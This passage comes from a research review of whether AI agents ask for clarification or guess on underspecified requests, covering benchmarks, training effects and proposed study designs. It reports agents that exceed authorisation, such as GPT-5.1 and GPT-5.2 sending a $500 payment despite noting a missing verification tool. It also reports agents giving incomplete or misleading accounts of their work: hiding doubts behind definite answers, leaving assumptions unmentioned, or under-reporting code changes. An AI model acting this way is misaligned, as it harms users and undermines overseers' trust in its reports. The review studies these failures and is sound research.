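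Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. The agents answered the complete and reduced versions of each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. The table compares the complete questions with the versions that had all this information removed. The last three columns show how the agents responded to the reduced questions.

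| Agent and benchmark | Score, complete | Score, reduced | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
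| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi-DR, ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR, DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

"Ask" means the agent asked for clarification instead of answering. "Assume" means it recognised the ambiguity, made an explicit assumption and went ahead. "Unaware" means it answered without any sign of noticing that something was missing. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The labels are based on the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, so users may never have seen some of the assumptions counted under "Assume".

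With one exception, agents were unaware of the gap in most runs. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, two fairly small models trained specifically for research, asked in at most 2% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18%, using the same framework and tools as DR Tulu. It asked much more often when more information was missing, and in less than 2% of runs on every benchmark when only the scope was removed.

### Good citations for the wrong question

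When given reduced questions, the agents answered a question that was no longer quite the user's and scored much lower, but their citations were about as accurate as before. Wen and colleagues checked how often a cited document supported the claim it was attached to. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 71% on complete questions to 69% on fully reduced ones, and for DR Tulu it stayed at about half. Neither change was statistically significant.

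In one example, the complete question was about the benefits and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that helps stop bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A user who checked the citations might not realise anything was wrong.

The fall in scores doesn't necessarily mean the agents inferred badly. Nothing in the reduced question suggested tonsils, and a broad answer would suit someone whose question really was broad. As with AmbigQA, agents lose points for lacking information they couldn't have had.

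Other details were recoverable. DR Tulu still got full marks for a question about methotrexate and eczema after "moderate-to-severe" was removed, because its answer covered severe cases anyway. When "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" were replaced with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", its answer still discussed the original substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The scores average over recoverable and unrecoverable details, so we can't tell from them how often agents were wrong about details they could have worked out.

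The agents' searches give some idea of where their assumptions came from. Wen and colleagues checked whether each word in a search had appeared in the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had already retrieved. They called the remaining words untraced and suggested that these came from the model's training. When the question was missing scope or terms, a smaller share of the search words came from the question, and the untraced share usually rose.

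Part of this is probably because a reduced question has fewer specific words to reuse. The agents could have made up the difference with terms from the documents they found, but they didn't. When given the fully reduced questions, all three agents retrieved more new documents, but DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR took up significantly fewer terms from what they had read, and GPT-5.4 showed no corresponding increase. The agents seem to have relied on a default more than they gathered evidence about what the question meant.

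### Stating an assumption does not make it right

Wen and colleagues compared runs in which the agent recognised an ambiguity and stated an assumption with runs in which it noticed no ambiguity. They tested four conditions: scope removed, terms removed, preferences removed, and everything removed. In three of the four, the runs with stated assumptions lost more quality.

One question was about the nets that *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap worms, but it had "a fungus" in place of the species name. DR Tulu said it was interpreting the question as covering two kinds of system, one of them a type of fungus that doesn't make such nets.

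The second part was about structures in the fruiting bodies of mushrooms, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The interpretation was stated openly, but it was still wrong.

Answers with stated assumptions may score lower because the questions are harder, not because stating an assumption makes the answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when it is mild enough for them to find a plausible reading anyway, and recognise it when the user's intent is much less certain. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 reduced questions are mild cases that lower the score by 0.1, and 20 are severe cases that lower it by 0.4, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If the agent states one on 15 severe cases and 5 mild ones, those runs lose 0.325 on average, while the other 80 lose about 0.12. The average loss is nearly three times as large in the runs with stated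 assumptions, although stating them made no difference. A fair comparison would have to match cases of equal difficulty.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, provide a check with newer models. They wrote 50 briefs for mechanical parts, and the agent had to turn each one into a precise specification of loads, supports and material for design software. Seven briefs left out a fact that affected the design. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had to make assumptions instead of asking, it got only two of these seven right, compared with 39 of the 40 complete briefs. (The other three described impossible designs, which it correctly refused.)

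GPT-6.1-Sol delivered all six wrong specifications as finished, though its closing messages listed the values it had guessed. All six passed the automatic validity checks. As with the research reports and their citations, those checks couldn't establish that the agent had solved the problem the user meant.

In a further run, Yang and Wang had the agent label the source of each value, including whether it was assumed. The agent marked assumptions in all eight specifications that turned out wrong, but also in 25 of the 39 that were right, leaving aside labels on material properties. So about a quarter of the specifications with a marked assumption were wrong, and none of the 14 without one were. A reviewer could use the labels to decide where to look, but not to separate good assumptions from bad ones. The sample is small, and Yang and Wang themselves decided which readings were correct.

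Whether an agent discloses its assumptions also depends on the model. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. GPT and Claude models, except for their smaller variants, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in missing information without telling the user. A user without a car might then book a room based on a travel plan that assumes they have one without saying so. But the study didn't score whether the assumptions were right, so it can't show that GPT and Claude models made better ones.

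Agents don't always ask about assumptions they recognise. When Yang and Wang let GPT-6.1-Sol ask freely, it got all 50 briefs right, but 45 of its 59 questions were about briefs that were already complete. When it could ask only about values it had labelled as assumed, it asked six questions and got three briefs wrong. In all three, it had labelled the mistaken value as assumed but hadn't asked about it. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same in two of its three errors. The models had noticed these gaps and were allowed to ask about them, so they may have been reluctant to ask or too confident that their assumptions were good enough.

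## Does training lower the tendency to ask, whatever the model can infer?

When Yang and Wang let GPT-6.1-Sol ask about values it had labelled as assumptions, it sometimes guessed anyway. That fits the suppressed-asking explanation, but it doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. Researchers would have to compare a model before and after training, and rule out that it just got better at inferring what was missing. The closest evidence so far is from open chat models. Training made some of them less likely to hold back from answering, but the largest drops came from training them to imitate example responses, not from reinforcement learning, which is the proposed cause in the incentive argument.

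### One model at each stage of its training

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as they stand. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model *abstains* if it doesn't give a definite answer. Asking for the weight counts, but so does replying "I don't know" or setting out several possible answers, so this is a broader measure than an ask rate. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

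The test included Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They started from Llama 3.1, a *base model* that had only learned to continue text. The model first imitated example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then learned to favour the better of two responses (direct preference optimisation). The last stage was reinforcement learning on maths problems and on instructions that a program can check. The table shows how often each version abstained when it should have, and how accurately it answered answerable questions.

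| Version | Abstained, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstained, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Tülu after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Tülu after preference optimisation | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 66% | 70% | 64% | 74% |

These averages cover every kind of unanswerable question, and they rose over the whole of training. The exception was questions with an *underspecified context*, where the accompanying material lacks a key fact, such as the figures in a maths problem or any details about the patient in a medical question. Training made Tülu worse at abstaining on these, and Kirichenko and colleagues chart a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. The 8B model's average hardly changed at that stage, so it must have improved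 on other kinds of question.

Better inference can't easily explain that drop, because a model can't infer figures that someone has deleted. The incentive argument doesn't explain it either, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward lucky guesses. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example prompts rarely lacked context, so the model mostly saw examples of answering.

Reinforcement learning then lowered abstention, but only by an average of two points for the 8B model and one point for the 70B. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear-cut reward for correct answers makes models worse at handling uncertainty. But Tülu's reinforcement learning used short problems rather than multi-step tasks with tools, so these results are weak evidence about how agentic training affects asking.

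A different category, *underspecified intent*, is the closest to an unclear request. Its questions leave out information needed to answer them, such as one that asks when "we" last missed the NCAA basketball tournament without naming the team. Kirichenko and colleagues don't list this category as an exception to the general improvement, so Tülu's training apparently didn't make the model worse on these questions.

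The last row of the table shows how much the abstention rate depends on the training recipe. Meta's version of the same 8B base model abstained 15 points more often than the finished Tülu, even though Tülu had the advantage of training on examples from one of the datasets in the test. At 70B, the two recipes produced almost equal rates. The base model is also an awkward baseline for these comparisons, because it hasn't learned to answer questions and the judge may have counted some of its rambling replies as abstentions.

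### Reasoning models abstain less

Kirichenko and colleagues found much larger drops when they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models those were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 itself. For s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 43% and 71%. Abstention fell by an average of 24 points, although both models became more accurate on answerable questions.

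The drop also appeared in maths and science, the subjects reasoning training focuses on. The models often made up the missing facts, then solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

This is the clearest published case of models getting better at a task while getting worse at noticing, or admitting, that they lack the information to do it. However, it does not directly test reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating the output of a larger reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect. All of these models are well over a year old.

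Both models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning, then gave the user a definite answer. That looks like suppression, but some of the doubt was probably habit. s1.1's developers trained it to stop and criticise its own work, and if the doubts in its reasoning were counted as abstentions, it would also have abstained on many questions that it could answer.

Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when a system prompt told them to ask for clarification if a question was unclear, with little increase in needless abstention. So the models could already recognise that some of the questions they had been answering lacked necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues think the underlying problem is that models can't reason well about uncertainty, and they doubt that a prompt can fix it.

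### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured how well models recognize ambiguous questions separately from how often they ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. Each model had to answer the questions in one setting and judge whether they were ambiguous in the other. Another model then checked which answers contained a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran everything twice, with and without Wikipedia passages about the topic.

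| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

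GPT-4o called 80.3% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them. It also called 61.9% of the clear questions ambiguous, so the gap is less impressive than it looks. Its sensitivity, a signal detection measure of how well it tells the two kinds of question apart, is about 0.55. An agent that asked on 80% of unclear requests and 20% of clear ones would score 1.68. Qwen2.5 14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. If these models had asked whenever they called a question ambiguous, most of them would have asked many users to clarify questions that were already clear.

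In the first setting, the models were also told to answer directly, which explains some of their failure to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that changing the instructions could take an agent from rarely asking to asking most of the time.

The effect of the passages is harder to attribute to better inference of intent. They raised the models' average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and made most models ask even less, but a passage about a film can't show which version the user meant. With the passages, GPT-4o got slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones (its sensitivity rose to about 0.68), yet it stopped asking clarifying questions entirely. Su and Cardie think models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable.

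If agents react in the same way, one that reads a company's files could become more willing to act even though it has learned nothing about what the user meant. But the effect may not carry over to agents. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far more gaps when it could look at the databases, because it discovered the gaps by looking there.

Su and Cardie blame the reward signal. They argue that human raters prefer responses that seem helpful, so models learn to hide their doubts. They didn't compare models at different stages of training, so their explanation remains a conjecture. They tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1.

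### Ambiguity in a model's internal activity

A model may detect that a question is ambiguous without showing it in its answer. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they read a question, before they wrote anything. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activity at one layer and predict whether the question is ambiguous. The probes were right 91–97% of the time on questions not used to train them.

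One neuron in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to predict ambiguity nearly as well as all the neurons in the same layer. The same neurons also predicted ambiguity in a second dataset.

These accuracies are much higher than those Su and Cardie got by asking models for a verdict, but the task was easier. Each clear question was an ambiguous question with some detail added, such as "in Russia" after a question about who was president. A probe can do well by detecting that such details are missing, and the signal did appear in the first few layers, where one would expect fairly superficial features. However, probes limited to the few key neurons classified 89–99% of ordinary trivia questions as clear. They had detected something that distinguishes vague questions from typical ones, though perhaps not a judgement that this particular user could mean two things.

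A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. So Zhang and colleagues also changed the activity of the key neurons while the models responded to 500 ambiguous questions that they would otherwise have answered directly. The researchers shifted the activity in the direction that separated clear questions from ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained.

| Model | Key neurons changed | Abstained, AmbigQA | Abstained, all neurons changed |
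|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% | 53.6% |

Steering the same neurons in the opposite direction made Llama answer 56.2% of the ambiguous questions on which it had abstained. So in Llama at least, activity that predicts ambiguity can also control whether the model answers, but by default it often wasn't strong enough to prevent an answer. This is roughly the internal pattern we would expect if the model's tendency to ask were suppressed.

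The direction Zhang and colleagues used mixes ambiguity with abstention, because the model had abstained on the ambiguous examples but not on the clear ones. The push may therefore have made the models more inclined to abstain on any question. Applying it to clear questions would have tested this, but they instead checked that their classifier would rarely flag clear questions for the treatment. They also counted refusals together with clarifying questions, so the 52.0% is not the rate at which the models asked questions.

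### A likely reading can justify silence

A model can identify two readings of a question, judge one much more likely, and be right not to ask. If it gives that reading a probability of 0.95, asking isn't worth the interruption unless a mistake would be very serious, but the model can still correctly call the question ambiguous. In their prompt, Su and Cardie defined an ambiguous question as one with more than one possible interpretation, and didn't ask how likely each was.

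This is a serious objection to the claim that the results show training suppressing the tendency to ask. Some AmbigQA questions have an obvious leading interpretation, such as the one about the Harry Potter film's release date. To show suppression, a study would need to find that the model goes ahead without asking when it considers the interpretations about equally likely, or when a mistake would have very serious consequences.

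The objection is much weaker against AbstentionBench, where many of the missing facts cannot be inferred. For example, a model cannot guess an unknown dog's weight well enough to justify a definite dose of prednisone. A model that gives a dose anyway either fails to detect that the weight is missing or detects it and answers regardless.

Evidence from agents has the same two interpretations. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks with tools. One task in each pair was fine to carry out. The other had a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction between two records, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. In some tasks, only the result of a tool call revealed the problem. In 74% of failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that result.

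A model can receive a result without understanding it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so they seem to have noticed too late. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and sent $500 anyway. Having a likely reading of the request doesn't justify that, because a mistaken payment does far more harm than a question. However, that case is about authorisation rather than what the user meant.

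### Paying models to ask

If training can suppress questions, it should also be able to restore them. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on HiL-Bench tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a further reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

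This reward favours asking even when the model is quite unsure that a question is relevant. Ignoring the final reward, a question with probability *q* of finding a gap has an expected reward of 0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 0.25. In a task with four gaps, finding one more also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks, separately for databases and for software, and tested it on 30 others of each type. Its questions improved in both precision and recall, so it didn't just learn to ask more of them. It also completed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on completing them. Training on one type of task also improved its questions on the other, but by less. With 30 test tasks of each type, a single task changes the completion rate by more than three percentage points, so the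 exact gains are uncertain.

This kind of training could presumably work both on a model that had learned not to ask and on one that had never learned when to ask. Trinh and colleagues describe the skill as "undertrained", which fits the second case. They report no comparison run in which the model could ask the same user but was rewarded only for completing the task. Such a run would have tested much more directly whether training suppresses asking.

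The result of such a run is hard to predict. If a task has one gap with two equally likely readings, asking raises the chance of success from a half to nearly one, so an agent that sometimes asks should learn to ask more. But if an agent has to resolve four gaps, as in a typical HiL-Bench task, and resolves each with a probability of 0.2, it succeeds in only 0.16% of attempts. Even if its questions improved a lot, raising that probability to 0.3, it would still succeed in less than 1% of attempts. Almost every attempt would fail, so the agent would learn very little about asking. Rewarding only success could therefore leave an agent bad at asking, even if a helpful user was available and questions were never penalised.

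This may be why some researchers add a separate reward for useful questions. *CIGAsk*, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), trains a model with a simulated user. The model gets the usual reward for its final answer, plus a reward for each clarifying question based on how much the exchange raises the likelihood of the correct answer. A separate model calculates that likelihood and stays fixed during training, so that the value of a question doesn't drift as the model asking it changes.

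A reward can also lower the ask rate by discouraging unhelpful questions. In the customer-service experiment on information gain, Deng and colleagues gave the model no reward for staying silent and a negative reward for questions whose answers made the correct actions harder to predict. The model went from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3, mostly by dropping questions that didn't help, and each task took about three fewer steps.

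### What successive releases show

Commercial developers don't usually release versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders mostly have to compare successive releases. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu and colleagues report how often each model held back on the flawed version of a task, counting only tasks where it handled the sound version correctly. This partly separates restraint from the ability to do the task. Two of their categories are close to underspecified requests, and the table lists OpenAI's models in order of release.

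| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | Average of all eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 22.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 54.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.5% | 44.2% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 66.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2% | 37.1% | 59.8% |

On tasks with a missing detail, newer models held back more often, whereas they would have held back less often if training had steadily suppressed questions. This agrees with HiL-Bench, where OpenAI's later models asked about more of the gaps. On ambiguous actions there was no steady trend. GPT-5.4 held back on 66.9% and GPT-5.5 on only 37.1%. Part of that fall may be chance, because each category has just 30 to 39 pairs. GPT-5.5 may also have had a lower tendency to ask, or been surer which action the user meant. Better inference is an unlikely explanation, because Liu and colleagues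 designed these tasks so that going ahead was wrong.

Other developers' models don't show a common trend either. Liu and colleagues found that abstention improved by 13 points across the Claude models they tested and by 22 points across the Gemini models, while DeepSeek's abstention got worse as its models became better at completing tasks. Some of these comparisons are between a small model and a larger one. Every release also differs from the last in its data, size and many stages of training, so these comparisons can't show that agentic reinforcement learning caused a change in abstention.

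### Before and after agentic reinforcement learning

The most useful evidence would come from testing one agent just before and just after agentic reinforcement learning, on the same underspecified requests and with a user who can answer questions. The study would have to measure how often the agent asks and how often its assumptions are correct, including on requests it used to ask about.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) has parts of this design. It follows a small open model, Qwen3-4B, through reinforcement learning in simulated environments, and measures how often the agent carries on with the same action after the researchers swap its task for a different one. An agent that does this isn't paying much attention to what the user wants. In one of the paper's set-ups, the agent sees the original task only after it asks about a part of the goal that is still open.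 Questions about how to carry out the task don't count. Running that set-up before and after training would show how the ask rate changes, but the accuracy of the agent's assumptions would need a separate measure.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares a larger model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training, including its tool calls, messages and final answers. Claude Opus 5.5 agents read each pair and sorted the earlier failures into types. The same method could count clarifying questions and unsupported assumptions. But the pairs came only from tasks that the model failed before training and solved afterwards. To detect whether training suppressed questions, researchers would also have to look at tasks where the trained model did worse, since a failure to ask could have caused the decline.

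One before-and-after comparison might not be enough, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes two runs that used the same 8B starting model, algorithm and software but different training tasks. The agent took 32% more turns per task after one run and 11% fewer after the other. If asking is equally sensitive to the training tasks, one developer's reinforcement learning could suppress questions while another's encouraged them. Training two copies of the same agent on the same underspecified tasks, one with a simulated user and one without, would show whether having no one to ask during training suppresses questions.

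## How can a study tell a well-grounded assumption from a guess?

To tell whether training suppresses questions, a study has to measure how often an agent asks and also show whether the agent had evidence for the choices it made without asking. If it did, those choices should match what users meant more often than the most common reading of the request does, and they should change when the evidence changes.

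A study could distinguish well-grounded assumptions from guesses in four steps, followed by four checks. Researchers have tried most of these parts separately, but no published study appears to combine them. The parts described without a named study are proposals.

### Finding the choices that change the result

The study should cover only choices that change the result. For programming tasks, *CONTRA* finds them by running code. A language model lists possible clarifying questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It discards a question if it is unrelated to the required behaviour or if the request already answers it. To show that the request answers a question, the model must cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

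The model then writes three programs for each of the two answers, and all six run on the same set of at least seven inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, so a bug in one program is less likely to look like a difference in meaning. The method keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

A question that fails this test may still matter, because the inputs may not have included the cases where the programs differ. The filtered list also needs human review. On a benchmark with 419 underspecified tasks, the list covered about half of the reference questions, and only 22% of the questions on it matched a reference question. Some of the others may point to real gaps that the benchmark missed.

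The same idea works outside programming. For the request to email active customers, researchers could produce the mailing list under both definitions of "active" and exclude the choice if the lists match.

### Fixing what the user meant

Researchers should record the user's intent before the agent starts, because people's views of what they wanted can shift once they see a result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent correctly reports a price from the website, but that price is only for state residents, and some of the children live elsewhere. The paper calls such a result *task-valid* (it satisfies the request as written) but not *user-valid* (it doesn't suit this user).

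In an experiment with 48 people reviewing an AI agent's data analyses, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants relied less on an extreme result when they also saw alternative analyses, but rarely suggested specific alternatives themselves. So if researchers ask users after a run what they had meant, some will probably endorse whatever the agent did.

A study can start from a complete specification and hide parts of it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took long, human-written descriptions of real photographs and used a language model to split them into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?". They then hid one to 15 of the details and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The hidden details serve as the unstated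 intent, and the checks show which of them the assistant got right.

Requests made by removing or blurring information need human review too. For *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of coding agents, GPT-4o altered programming problems in this way. Three senior software engineers then checked that each request required assumptions and resembled something a user would write. They discarded or rewrote about 12% of the items.

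A study with real users could ask them to write down everything they want, set that aside, and then write the short request they would normally send. The study should also include each intent about as often as it occurs in real use. The Microsoft test gave every reading of a request equal weight, so an agent lost points for choosing the one nearly everyone means.

### Reading the assumption from the work

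The agent's final message often leaves out choices it made. *CONTRA* measures this with an add-on for Claude Code. One model extracts the decisions that the agent reports, and another reviews the request and the code changes without seeing that report. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the two models together listed 262 decisions. Of these, 116 came only from the independent review, 89 only from the agent's report and 57 from both.

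A study that relied only on the agent's account would therefore have missed 44% of the decisions, and one that relied only on the review would have missed 34%. Not all of these decisions are assumptions about intent, because the list also includes work the agent postponed and changes beyond the request. A model did the review, so some entries may be unimportant.

In one example, a developer asked for support for Brotli, a compression format. The agent made the software advertise every format that a companion package could handle, including one the developer hadn't mentioned. In its closing message, the agent said only that Brotli was now included when available and that it had updated the documentation. The add-on produced a test that could distinguish this version from one that added only Brotli.

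For tasks that involve actions, the log of tool calls is the best evidence. Liu and colleagues used these logs to check whether an agent had taken the action it should have withheld, and a language model judged the final message separately. An agent that cancelled a flight and then said it couldn't proceed got no credit for stopping.

Researchers could also plant records that show how the agent interpreted the request. In the customer database, they could add one person who logged in but paid nothing and another who paid by automatic renewal without logging in. They could then tell which definition the agent used by checking which of the two received the email, regardless of what the agent wrote in its closing message.

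### Comparing the score with a simple default

The study then scores each assumption against the user's recorded intent and compares the total with a baseline that always picks the most common reading. An agent that only matches the baseline shows no sign of using evidence about particular users. Accuracy for users who meant something less common is worth reporting separately, because the baseline gets all of them wrong.

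Pranav M R and colleagues show why it helps to measure guessing separately from asking. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with a simulated user. When the model could ask one question for each hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the training improved its questions but not its guesses. The 14.8% includes both details inferred from clues in the request and details that matched common defaults. To separate the two, a study also needs to measure how often the most common reading is correct.

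### Removing the cue

This check runs every task twice, once with the *cue* and once without it. The cue is the evidence that points to what the user meant, such as a written definition of "active" in the finance folder. If the agent was using the cue, removing it should lower the agent's accuracy towards the baseline, and the agent should also ask more if it is willing to ask. If its accuracy doesn't change, its correct answers came from a default or from other evidence.

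*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used this layout to study how models explain their answers. It presented each multiple-choice question with and without a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, X. The effect of the cue is

P(answer is X, with the cue) − P(answer is X, without it).

The same subtraction would measure how much an agent's assumption depends on a definition in a file.

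Pairing tasks also exposes agents that behave the same way whatever they find. Liu and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the agent carried out the sound task and did not act on the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

### Swapping the user

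Removing a file can make an agent suspicious because something is missing. A study can instead keep the request the same and replace the cue with one that supports a different assumption. For example, one company's folder could define an active customer by logins and another's by paid orders. An agent with grounded assumptions should produce different lists of active customers for the two companies. Dong and colleagues used the same principle in their questions about tools. A humidifier suits a very dry room but not a wet one, so the model has to consider the room's condition.

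*When Contextual Inference Fails* is the closest published example of swapping the user. Its two simulated partners, Pia and Lisa, sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks to stack. Repeating the colour or number from the previous structure is always right with Pia, but right in only four of 12 cases with Lisa. The model sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn which partner to trust.

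The model gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. By the rule for asking, a question was worthwhile whenever the model was less than 75% sure, so an ideal builder would soon stop asking Pia and start asking Lisa. The table shows the average number of questions asked over 20 instructions from each partner, 12 of which were underspecified.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
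|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted its questions much to the partner. Gemini asked about nearly every underspecified instruction, although it could have saved points by trusting Pia. GPT-5.1 did worse than a builder that followed the clear instructions correctly and otherwise always repeated the previous colour or number. Such a builder would have got 32 of the 40 structures (80%) right.

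These differences showed up because asking a question carried a penalty. In a pilot without the penalty, the models asked about almost every underspecified instruction. Such a test can't distinguish an agent that asks because it is unsure from one that always asks.

### Forcing an answer on every item

An agent's accuracy on the requests it didn't ask about can be misleading, as the ten-request example showed. Suppose a cautious agent and a bold one would make the same choices on 100 requests if neither asked any questions, getting 48 of the 50 easy ones right and 25 of the 50 hard ones. The cautious agent asks about only the hard requests, so its assumptions are 96% accurate. The bold agent never asks, so its assumptions are 73% accurate. They infer intent equally well, and the cautious agent scores higher only because it asks about the hard requests.

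A *forced-answer test* removes this problem by making the agent commit to an interpretation of every request. The simplest way is to stop the agent from asking questions, as Pranav M R and colleagues did. But removing that option from the start may make the agent investigate more than usual.

A study could avoid this by letting the agent work normally until it asks a question, then saving a copy of the run. The user answers in the original run but is unavailable in the copy, so there the agent has to choose based on what it has found so far. If the agent never asks, the choice it makes in the normal run counts as its forced answer.

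### Plotting ask rate against accuracy

The last check compares two versions of a model at equal accuracy. Researchers group the requests by the strength of the evidence, then measure each version's forced-answer accuracy and ask rate in every group. They need groups because the agent's answer to a single request with one recorded intent is either right or wrong, so they can only measure an accuracy rate, such as 60%, across many requests.

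In this invented example, the three groups are the same size, and each cell gives forced-answer accuracy followed by ask rate.

| Evidence in the files | Old version | New version, better inference | New version, suppressed asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 80% | 60% / 80% | 60% / 57% |
| Indirect clues | 70% / 55% | 90% / 15% | 70% / 39% |
| Written definition | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 4% |

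Both new versions ask questions on about a third of requests overall, down from 47%. On a graph of ask rate against accuracy, the old version's three points form a downward curve. In the version with better inference, the group with indirect clues moves along that curve, because the agent asks less as it becomes more accurate there. In the version with suppressed asking, the whole curve is lower, so the agent asks less even where it is no more likely to be right.

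*Represented but misread* (2026) made a similar comparison on a different task, telling AI-written text from human writing. It gave the same texts and prompts to models from before and after their later training, and measured how well they could tell the two kinds of text apart separately from their bias towards one answer. To calculate the uncertainty, it resampled whole groups of related texts instead of single texts. A study of agents should resample whole companies or folders, because requests about the same files are not independent tests.

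### Separating overconfidence from unwillingness

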